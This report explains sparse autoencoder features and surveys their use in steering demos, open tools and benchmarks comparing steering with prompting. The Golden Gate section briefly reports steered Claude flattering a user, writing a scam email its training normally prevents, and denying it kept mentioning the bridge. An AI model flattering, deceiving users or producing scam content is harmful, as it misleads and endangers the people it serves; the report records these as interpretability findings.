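# Sparse autoencoder features in industry and open tools: what the deployments show

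## How sparse autoencoder features are read and changed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of a few active components out of many thousands or millions. The components are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single recognisable concept, such as a famous bridge, a bug in code or a flattering tone. Researchers first developed the method on small language models. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that it also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and soon let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version with one feature amplified. Since then the Japanese company Rakuten has used features to screen messages for personal data, and AI developers have cited them in audits of their own models.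 Cheaper methods exist for nearly all of these jobs.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the list has 3,584 entries. Most SAEs in practical use work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

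Reading these numbers one neuron at a time works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. This can work because any one passage involves only a few concepts, so overlapping directions rarely interfere with each other. Neurons may be easier to interpret than that example suggests, though. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the case in its title for units that the model already has.

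If concepts are directions and few of them are present at once, a second network can try to recover them. The SAE does so in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b'$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector for one token. The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero, which gives $z$, a vector with one value per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h}$ by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The direction of feature $i$, $d_i$, is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$.

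Nobody gives the SAE a list of concepts. Training consists of feeding it activations, often billions of them, and adjusting both matrices to lower a loss:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. For a given training method and number of features, more sparsity usually reduces fidelity, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*.

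An SAE's width is its total number of features, and its expansion factor is the width divided by the length of $h$. L0 is the number of features active on a token, which researchers usually report as an average. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, so their expansion factors ran from 1 to 256. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million and an average L0 below 300. Google's more recent open release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), offers widths from 16,000 to a million and target L0s from 10 to 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding and steering features.

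The choice of $\sigma$ determines which features count as active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature values. Because this penalty increases with the size of the values as well as the number of active features, the SAE systematically underestimates the values of features that are present, an effect called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced ReLU with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. TopK fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each feature its own threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Its penalty counts active features instead of summing their values. A tiny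 shift in the threshold leaves this count unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient for training, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from values close to the threshold.

No SAE captures everything. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. They found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in that SAE, although the model could list them all. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept.

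### A worked example

Take an imaginary model whose activations are only four numbers long, and an SAE with eight features: width 8, expansion factor 2. On the last token of "How long should I boil the eggs?" the activation is $h = (4,\ 4.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.1)$. Before $\sigma$, the encoder's results for the eight features are

$$0.3,\quad 5,\quad -1.1,\quad 0.2,\quad -0.4,\quad -2,\quad 2,\quad 0.1$$

ReLU would leave five features active, three of them barely. TopK with $k = 2$, or JumpReLU with every threshold at 1, keeps only feature 2 (at 5) and feature 7 (at 2), so L0 on this token is 2. Let their directions be $d_2 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $d_7 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, and let $b'$ be zero. The decoder then gives

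$$\hat{h} = 5d_2 + 2d_7 = (4,\ 3,\ 0,\ 0) + (0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0) = (4,\ 4.2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$$

The 0.1 in the last place, which the SAE missed, is the reconstruction error. In this example, feature 2 is labeled "cooking" and feature 7 is labeled "questions".

The simplest way to read features is with a detector that raises a flag whenever a single feature passes a threshold, such as when feature 2 exceeds 1. Another way is an SAE probe, a small classifier that takes many feature values as input. A probe for requests for cooking advice might compute $0.5z_2 + z_7 - 3$, which comes to 1.5 here. Logistic regression, the usual kind of small classifier, converts that into a probability of about 82%. Much of the appeal of a probe is that a person can look at the weights and see which features it relies on.

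Messages have many tokens, so practitioners often take each feature's highest value across the message. TopK makes this awkward, because whether a feature stays active depends on how strongly other features activate. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an SAE for GPT-4o with $k = 64$, then replaced TopK with a shared JumpReLU threshold for probing so that each feature could be computed without the others.

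The other use is changing the model's output, or feature steering. One can add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding $3d_7$ gives $(4,\ 6,\ 4,\ 0.1)$, and the later layers carry on from there. Or one can clamp the feature, which means fixing its value at some number $c$ and leaving the other features and the reconstruction error as they were:

$$h' = h + (c - z_7)\,d_7$$

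With $c = 5$, this produces the same vector as before, but the two operations give different results on other tokens. Where feature 7 is at zero, adding 3 raises it to 3, while clamping raises it to 5. Where it is at 8, adding 3 raises it to 11, while clamping lowers it to 5. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token and expressed each setting as a multiple of the feature's maximum value on the SAE's training data. At 10 times that maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Settings around 100 times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Interesting effects mostly required values outside the normal range. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature alone, when several related ones would normally rise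 together.

### Where labels come from, and how they mislead

Training produces numbered directions without names, so another language model usually names them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure, in which a language model sees texts that activate a feature to different degrees and writes a short description of the feature. A model that sees only the description then predicts where the feature will be active in other text, and the label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. Other scoring methods are more direct. For example, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the match between label and text from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating text).

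There are no known correct labels to check feature labels against. Language models both write and grade them, and this circularity worries Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *DECODE*. They sort the failures by origin, which is useful because the remedies differ. Sometimes the labelling model misses a shared spelling pattern or topic, and a better prompt may fix the label. Rewording the label doesn't help when the feature itself activates on unrelated texts, or when two features divide one concept arbitrarily. Nor does it repair a related defect, feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature activates instead.

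A label can score well and still describe its feature wrongly. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every use of "stop" scored well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly. Another feature, with a label about living rooms, detected the phrase in English but did not activate on the French translation. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature for the word "Hates" in film titles had the label "third-person singular verbs".

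These mistakes matter more in deployment than in a research demo. A company that filtered messages with the living-room feature would learn of the mistake with French from its users. Templeton and colleagues found that labels fit strong activations well but weak ones less well, so a detector with a low threshold catches plenty of text that its label doesn't describe. A label drawn from the texts that activate a feature is also only a guess about what will happen when someone turns the feature up. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) objects to steering because a feature's interpretation can fail to hold from one context to the next. In a safety audit, a deception feature may be active because the model is reading about a lie, and Templeton and colleagues warn against treating such a feature as evidence that the model lies. Labels seem to deserve about as much trust as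 *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives its own, which it calls "brief interpretability anchors".

### The cheaper rivals

Prompting changes a model's behaviour by putting an instruction into its input, while fine-tuning continues its training on examples of the wanted behaviour. The closest alternative to feature steering is the contrastive vector. To make one, researchers average the model's activations on prompts that show a trait and subtract the average on matched prompts that do not. They then add the difference to the model's activations, as they would a feature's direction. This avoids training an SAE, which *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes as costly and difficult compared with earlier techniques such as steering vectors and probes.

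In seven cases, Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with a contrastive vector built from the one or two pairs of examples that had been enough to find the feature. The vector steered about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The choice of cases favored features, because they had picked ones where feature steering already worked, and they say that vectors made from more examples might do as well or better. The advantage they expect to last is that an SAE may reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, whereas a contrastive vector requires someone to name the trait in advance.

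For detection, the main alternatives to SAE features are the LLM judge and the raw-activation probe. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a text and classifies or grades it, with no access to activations. Kantamneni and colleagues had three LLM judges re-mark a standard set of sentences for grammaticality, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the original marks. A judge takes minutes to set up, but it has to run a language model over every message. A raw-activation probe needs almost no extra compute, because it is a small classifier on numbers that the main model has already computed. In the egg example, it would put weights on the four entries of $h$ instead of the eight entries of $z$. Since the SAE computes $z$ from $h$, it cannot add information. It can at most rearrange the information so that a classifier can learn from fewer or messier examples.

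Kantamneni and colleagues tested that possibility on 113 classification tasks. They measured whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved performance, using validation data to choose the best method for each task. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance dropped slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or imbalanced either. SAE probes did no better than plain logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

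The same experiments show how easily a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that used every token in a text beat single-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. The result covers two open models and one kind of task, so it does not rule out that features help elsewhere. But a deployment that is not compared with a strong alternative does not show whether SAE features work better than other methods.

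### What counts as a deployment

In this report, "deployment" means using SAE features for a purpose beyond studying SAEs, or offering them to others for such a purpose. This includes public demos, open tools, paid products, working filters and developers' audits of their own models.

The evidence from these uses is very uneven. A demo can show that a feature influences what the model writes, but not whether a one-line prompt would have done the same. Controlled tests can show that, but only for the tasks they cover and only if the testers gave the rival method a fair amount of tuning. Downloads and follow-up papers for open tools measure interest. A company's decision to sell feature steering, or to stop selling it, reflects customers, staffing and cost as well as how well the method works. A field comparison on one firm's data comes closest to showing whether the method is useful in practice,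 though results may differ on another firm's data.

Audits are harder to evaluate because usually nobody has an independent record of what was there to find. When a developer reports that certain features became more active in its new model, outsiders see only the features it chose to report. In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and a second team, which does not know what it is, looks for it. Anyone can then check the second team's answer against what was planted. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

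## Public steering demonstrations

Golden Gate Claude came out of research testing whether the SAE method would work on a commercial model. Researchers had worried that it would become unworkable at that scale. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The largest SAE had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

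### One feature out of 34 million

Only about 12 million features in that SAE were live, which limits how rare a concept it is likely to capture. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE had roughly an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency in the training text was one divided by the number of live features. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live features for the same chance. A world-famous bridge comes up often enough that an SAE is likely to have a feature for it. Larger SAEs also divide concepts more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

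To see what activates the bridge feature, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand examples. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges and other landmarks. The feature was also the most active, on average, in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

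When researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude described itself as the bridge. This was a meaningful test of the feature's label because they had worked out the label from passages where the feature was active and steered on prompts where it was inactive, so the result could have contradicted the label. Steering other features also produced behavior that matched their labels. With a sycophantic-praise feature set to five times its maximum activation, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". A scam-email feature made Claude write a scam email, which its training normally prevents. When the researchers clamped a code-error feature to a large negative value and showed Claude a program with a bug, it predicted what the program would have printed without the bug.

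One case comes closer to a practical use. When asked to forget a word, Claude normally replies that it has, which is false because a language model cannot delete part of its input on request. The researchers looked at which features were active just before this reply and found one for inner conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. They had not been looking for such a feature, and they value SAEs for this kind of discovery. But this was one prompt, and they did not report whether asking Claude to be honest would also have worked.

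### Twenty-four hours online

The paper came out on 21 May 2024. Two days later Anthropic opened the steered model to the public and announced it in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). For 24 hours, users could reach the model by clicking a small bridge logo on the Claude website. When asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". The recipe it gave him for chocolate-covered pretzels included an instruction to wipe away any fog.

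A user called riceissa posted a longer conversation in *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024). A notice with each reply warned against expecting reasonable answers. When asked who it was, the model said it was Claude and had no physical form, but was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. This reply is milder than the one in the research paper. The public version may have used a lower feature value, but Anthropic did not say what value it used online. The user then proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco and the bridge for ten replies. The model mentioned "the iconic San Francisco bridge" while agreeing to play, and lost every round. When the user asked why it kept bringing up the bridge, it denied doing so.

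The steered model's replies lost much more coherence than grammar. In UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a lab member describes collecting replies from the demo and presenting them to Claude 3 Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient. Claude 3 Opus diagnosed confabulation and perseveration (getting stuck on one subject) but found grammar and fluency preserved. The framing made such a diagnosis very likely, so the exercise is more of a joke than a measurement, but the diagnosis fits the posted conversations.

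Anthropic said that it had neither asked the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it, and called the demo "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This is a fair description of the intervention, but the effects were far less precise. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collected reactions at the time. One user complained that the model was misreading questions as well as drifting towards the bridge, and wished that Anthropic had provided a slider for the strength of the change. Others saw promise in a model with an enthusiasm, and one thought it would be an excellent way to learn about a topic if he could choose which one.

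### Steering a model on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, an open-source website founded by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, hosts SAEs for open models and lets visitors try them, including with a steering slider. Its manual page *Steering* compares the tool to Golden Gate Claude, except that visitors can choose which features to steer.

The user chooses a model from a menu, then searches for a feature by its label. Each feature the user adds gets its own strength slider. A positive strength adds the feature's direction to the activations, and a negative strength subtracts it. The user then types a message and sees the ordinary model's reply on the left and the steered model's reply on the right. A button saves the chat and creates a link to it.

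The side-by-side view improves on Golden Gate Claude, where users couldn't see what the model would have written without steering. A single pair of replies can still be misleading, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the two replies may differ by chance alone. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero removes the problem.

Steering strength has no common scale. A value of 8.5 worked best for the Llama feature described below, whereas Neuronpedia's sample code for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, sets a strength of 38.5 and then multiplies it by four. The default method is simple addition. One of the two alternatives multiplies the part of the activation that already lies along the feature's direction, and the other caps it. Neither alternative holds a feature at a fixed value, which is the method Templeton and colleagues used.

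Users can also upload their own vectors, including contrastive ones, and steer with them on the same page. Someone who doubts that an SAE is needed can therefore try contrastive vectors, which take less compute to make, on the same model and prompts. Assistant Axis, a later demo that Neuronpedia made with Anthropic, applies the ceiling method to a single vector in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its stated aim is to reduce harmful or sycophantic replies.

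### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) of Hugging Face tried a similar experiment on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower as the landmark. He knew of no earlier public reproduction.

He used existing SAEs, which covered seven of the model's 32 layers, and searched their feature labels on Neuronpedia. He excluded features about Paris, towers in general or fragments of the word "Eiffel", which left 19 candidates. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words and those in late layers to the words the model is about to write, so he looked in the middle layers. Layer 15 had one clear candidate, feature 21576, with a maximum value of 4.77 in the training data.

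His first attempts, on Neuronpedia, showed that steering is sensitive to both the strength and the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, but the Eiffel Tower appeared in the answer at 11.

Anthropic's settings of five to ten times the feature's maximum did not carry over to Llama. They would mean strengths of about 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 broke the model, and Louapre could not explain why the models differed. Such values were too large for Llama because its activation vector at layer 15 has a length of roughly 15 to 17, so a strength of 48 would add a vector about three times as long. The same calculation for Claude 3 Sonnet would need details of the model's size that Anthropic has not published.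 A multiple of a feature's maximum is probably a poor unit for comparing models.

To find the best strength, Louapre needed a score. He had an LLM judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept inclusion ($c$, whether the answer refers to the tower), instruction following ($i$) and fluency ($f$). He combined these as a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

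with $H = 0$ if any of the three is zero. An ordinary average would have picked the unsteered model as the winner, since it gets nearly full marks for two of the three. Under the harmonic mean, an answer that ignores the tower scores nothing, and so does gibberish about the tower.

He then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below a strength of 5, the model behaved normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction following fell abruptly. Above 10, it wrote strings of the letter E and mentioned the tower less often. The best value was 8.5, about half the length of a typical activation at that layer and a little under twice the feature's maximum. Even at 8.5, results varied widely between prompts, so no single strength worked well for all of them.

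Louapre compared steering with prompting on 400 fresh prompts. The prompted version left the activations unchanged and used the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message, to tell the model to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model scored 1.67 out of 2, and the steered model, with the feature added at 8.5, scored 0.44. The steered model's averages on the individual measures were higher, at 1.03 for concept inclusion, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. But an answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an overall average of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one measure.

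The prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency, about twice the steered model's score. Two possible objections to the test don't explain this gap. The test arguably favoured the prompt, which asked for exactly what the judge scored, and the judge was strict, sometimes giving no credit for mentions of Paris or a large metal structure.

Louapre then improved the steering by clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5, which produced more references to the tower without worsening the other scores. This result contradicts what AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, found for Gemma models. Clamping may work better because adding overshoots once the model is already writing about the tower. Louapre also wonders whether clamping overcomes other features that suppress the tower, but he did not test this. Lowering the temperature and penalizing repeated words then made the answers more fluent,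 although these settings fix the symptoms and are not part of feature steering.

Louapre's last experiment bears on Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that steering requires extreme values because it changes only one feature. If so, raising several related features should help a lot. He tuned two features together and then eight, from four middle layers, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try based on earlier results. Fluency and instruction following improved somewhat, references to the tower became slightly rarer, and the overall score hardly changed. This may be because the features are near-duplicates, or because the scores were so noisy that the search missed the best combination. About 20% of prompts still led to a zero on at least one score, apparently even with the improvements, and Louapre reports that the steered model still did worse than the prompted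 one.

### What a demonstration proves

The bridge and tower demonstrations both support the claim that a feature can cause behaviour, and coincidence is not a plausible explanation for their results. Turning up the feature labelled for the bridge makes the model write about the bridge. Louapre's version uses an open model and published code, and it tests a range of strengths, with references to the tower appearing as the feature is turned up.

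It is less clear that the feature's direction is the model's concept of the bridge. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector that makes a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary SAE features may well not do the same. But his results show that a steering effect at one strength doesn't establish what the direction means at another, and Golden Gate Claude ran at one undisclosed strength.

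Steering does not require an SAE. In Mowshowitz's round-up, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests that much of the excitement about the demo came from people who had never seen steering before. Researchers had been steering smaller models with other vectors for some time, and he considered the demo different "in degree not kind". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with single neurons, which need no extra training, and report that this worked about as well as trained methods.

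The sharpest criticism at the time came from the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who published ten predictions about the paper before it appeared. He gave at least an 80% chance to each of three kinds of demonstration, such as turning hand-picked features up and down. He gave 25% or less to each of seven more demanding results, such as removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods could. Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024* that only the first three had happened. He called the examples cherry-picked and worried that Anthropic was overselling them as safety work. Mowshowitz thought this standard unreasonable for a paper that asked whether the method works at all, and pointed out that Anthropic had also published 3,000 randomly chosen features.

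Casper's complaint fits the public demo well, though Mowshowitz has a point about the paper. The announcement distinguished steering from a system prompt by its mechanism but did not compare their results. Louapre compared them for one concept in one small model, and the prompt worked much better. He did not test whether steering is harder for a user to override, a possible advantage that riceissa's game hints at. In that game, the user repeatedly told the model to stop mentioning the bridge, and it could not comply. A model following a system prompt might have stopped sooner. This persistence could be a strength or a fault, depending on who wants the behaviour, and nobody measured it in either demonstration.

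Casper wanted researchers to fix a list of changes before looking at the features, and to compare SAEs with other ways of making those changes. Five months after the demo, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described the company's earlier steering experiments as qualitative and measured how steering affects social biases.

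## Controlled tests of feature steering

For its study of social bias, Anthropic reused the SAE that contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers picked 29 features, most with labels about bias or politics, and ran every feature through every test to see what steering changed besides its target. They did much less to compare steering with other methods. Two other experiments made that comparison and got opposite results. SAE features did far worse than a prompt on the benchmark AxBench but beat the alternatives in a coding task called Sieve.

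### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers added each feature's direction to the activations at strengths, or steering factors, from −20 to 20. They first measured the effect on the model's general ability, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside this "sweet spot". The limits were about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

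The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of what happens as the steering factor moves out of that range. Durmus and colleagues steered a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked Claude to finish a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered six endings and called the nurse "he" in one and "she" or "her" in others. At a factor of 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and added a note about men in nursing. At 12, it no longer mentioned the nurse and rambled about the lack of men in elementary teaching.

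To measure bias, the team used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that can elicit stereotyped answers in nine categories, including age, disability and religion. The best result came from a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance". Steering with it at a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature also tended to lower bias in all nine categories, though accuracy may have fallen slightly.

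Other features had effects that no one would expect from their labels. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic suggests that the steered model emphasized gender so much that the benchmark counted its answers as more biased. The label also gave only a topic and did not indicate whether turning the feature up would make the model more or less biased.

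Results were similarly mixed on the opinion questions, which covered abortion and immigration. A pro-life feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a left-wing feature lowered it by 47. But the pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9. A political neutrality feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. It may push answers toward an even split, since it also moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%.

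Anthropic calls these off-target effects. Some of them may reflect which opinions appear together in Claude's training text, in which case a more precise feature would not remove them. The appendix has some evidence for this, because prompts had off-target effects too. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on each topic, each giving Claude an opinion to express. The abortion prompts moved anti-abortion answers over a range of about 70 points, from 12.8% to 83%, and anti-immigration answers over a range of 35 points, half the size of the intended effect. For the pro-life feature, the off-target effect was 43% of the intended one, which is hardly different given how noisy the measurements were with only ten answers sampled per question. Prompts also had unexpected effects, as when one that was "strongly" against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers than one that was "generally"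 against it.

Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither feature steering nor prompting is clearly better, but they compared the two only on political opinions. Their most promising finding was that the feature lowered BBQ scores, but they did not check whether a prompt asking Claude to weigh several perspectives would have lowered them as much. They also did not test contrastive vectors.

### AxBench

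*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on the same test. Its concepts come from the feature labels for Gemma Scope, Google's open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote training and evaluation texts for each concept. In the steering half of the benchmark, Gemma answers ordinary instructions while each method steers the answer toward a concept. The instruction might be to write a poem, for example, and the concept might be baseball. An LLM judge scores the answers for concept, instruction following and fluency, and the three scores are combined as in Louapre's experiment. The benchmark uses five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the result.

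The prompting method is very simple. Another language model writes an instruction for Gemma to include the concept, which goes before the request.

The table gives the scores for steering Gemma 2 9B on 500 concepts at two layers. The last two rows come from a reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction in the input | 1.075 | 1.072 |
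| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | A contrastive vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | The feature that has the concept as its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues | No selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
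| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues | Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting beat every other method, and the SAE features scored less than a fifth as much. They also lost to the contrastive vector, a more direct comparison because both methods add a single direction to the activations. The other half of the benchmark tests how well a method identifies texts that involve a concept. Contrastive vectors and similar methods did best there, and Wu and colleagues judged SAEs uncompetitive on both halves.

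AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, which affects the results for SAEs in two ways. It helps SAEs because somebody has already found a feature for every concept tested, which may not be true of the concept a real user has in mind. It also hurts them because a label may be wrong, and when a mislabeled feature fails to produce the concept, AxBench counts this as a failure of steering. Most of the replies to AxBench are about this second problem.

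### Choosing features by what they do

Arad and colleagues argue that features for steering should not be chosen by the texts that activate them. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma was active on the word "primary". Turning it up had no visible effect until the strength was so high that the model wrote "school school school", as though continuing from "primary". The words that activated a feature in layer 22 did not match those it promoted, but turning it up made the model write fluently about hair.

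To find features of the second kind, they use an output score. Each feature's direction can be translated into a list of the tokens that it would promote if it acted directly on the model's output. The test feeds the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turns the feature up strongly, and finds the token from that list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the model gets the value

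$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and the output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, $P$ is almost the same as $p$. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept. High scores are mostly found in the last third of the model's layers.

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features made SAE steering two to three times better, bringing it close to LoRA. The table suggests that selection had a more modest effect. At layer 31, their features scored 0.387 before any selection, against 0.140 in AxBench, so most of the improvement there came from something else, presumably how they applied the steering. Selection raised the score by about a fifth at layer 31 and nearly doubled it at layer 20. A threshold of only 0.01 also discarded about 60% of the features they sampled across the two Gemma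 models, so the higher scores don't help someone who wants to steer towards one of the discarded concepts.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested more broadly whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three open models and scored each on the accuracy of its feature labels and on steering in AxBench. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the more accurate labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among the least sparse.

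The paper's own selection rule measures how confident the model is about its next token by averaging the log probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens, then picks the features that change this average the most, in either direction. It doesn't use the labels. Features chosen this way steered 52.52% better on average than those chosen by output score, and among them, label quality no longer correlated with steering performance. This counts against the usual argument for SAEs, that users can read the labels and then steer with the feature they want.

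*Steering LLMs?* reports more favorable results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the feature labels were at fault, so they made new ones from posts that users had tagged by topic on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched a feature to a tag, such as "baseball", if the feature was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then clamped each feature at the strength that worked best for it. On several forums, the features scored about as high on AxBench as LoRA had in the original tests.

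Prompting still scored higher than feature steering. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with their simple tags than with the old labels, and LoRA might have too. There is firmer evidence that the new labels describe what the features cause, because steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone. The remaining gap is in fluency and instruction following, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to steering itself. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

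Other work steers with several features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. SAEs often split a concept among several similar features, and some of those left out steer about as well as those picked. In a thesis, Gerlach steered with small sets of features that a person can inspect and got better results than other training-free methods, both on emotions and on AxBench. Both findings seem at odds with Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, where using eight features instead of one hardly helped.

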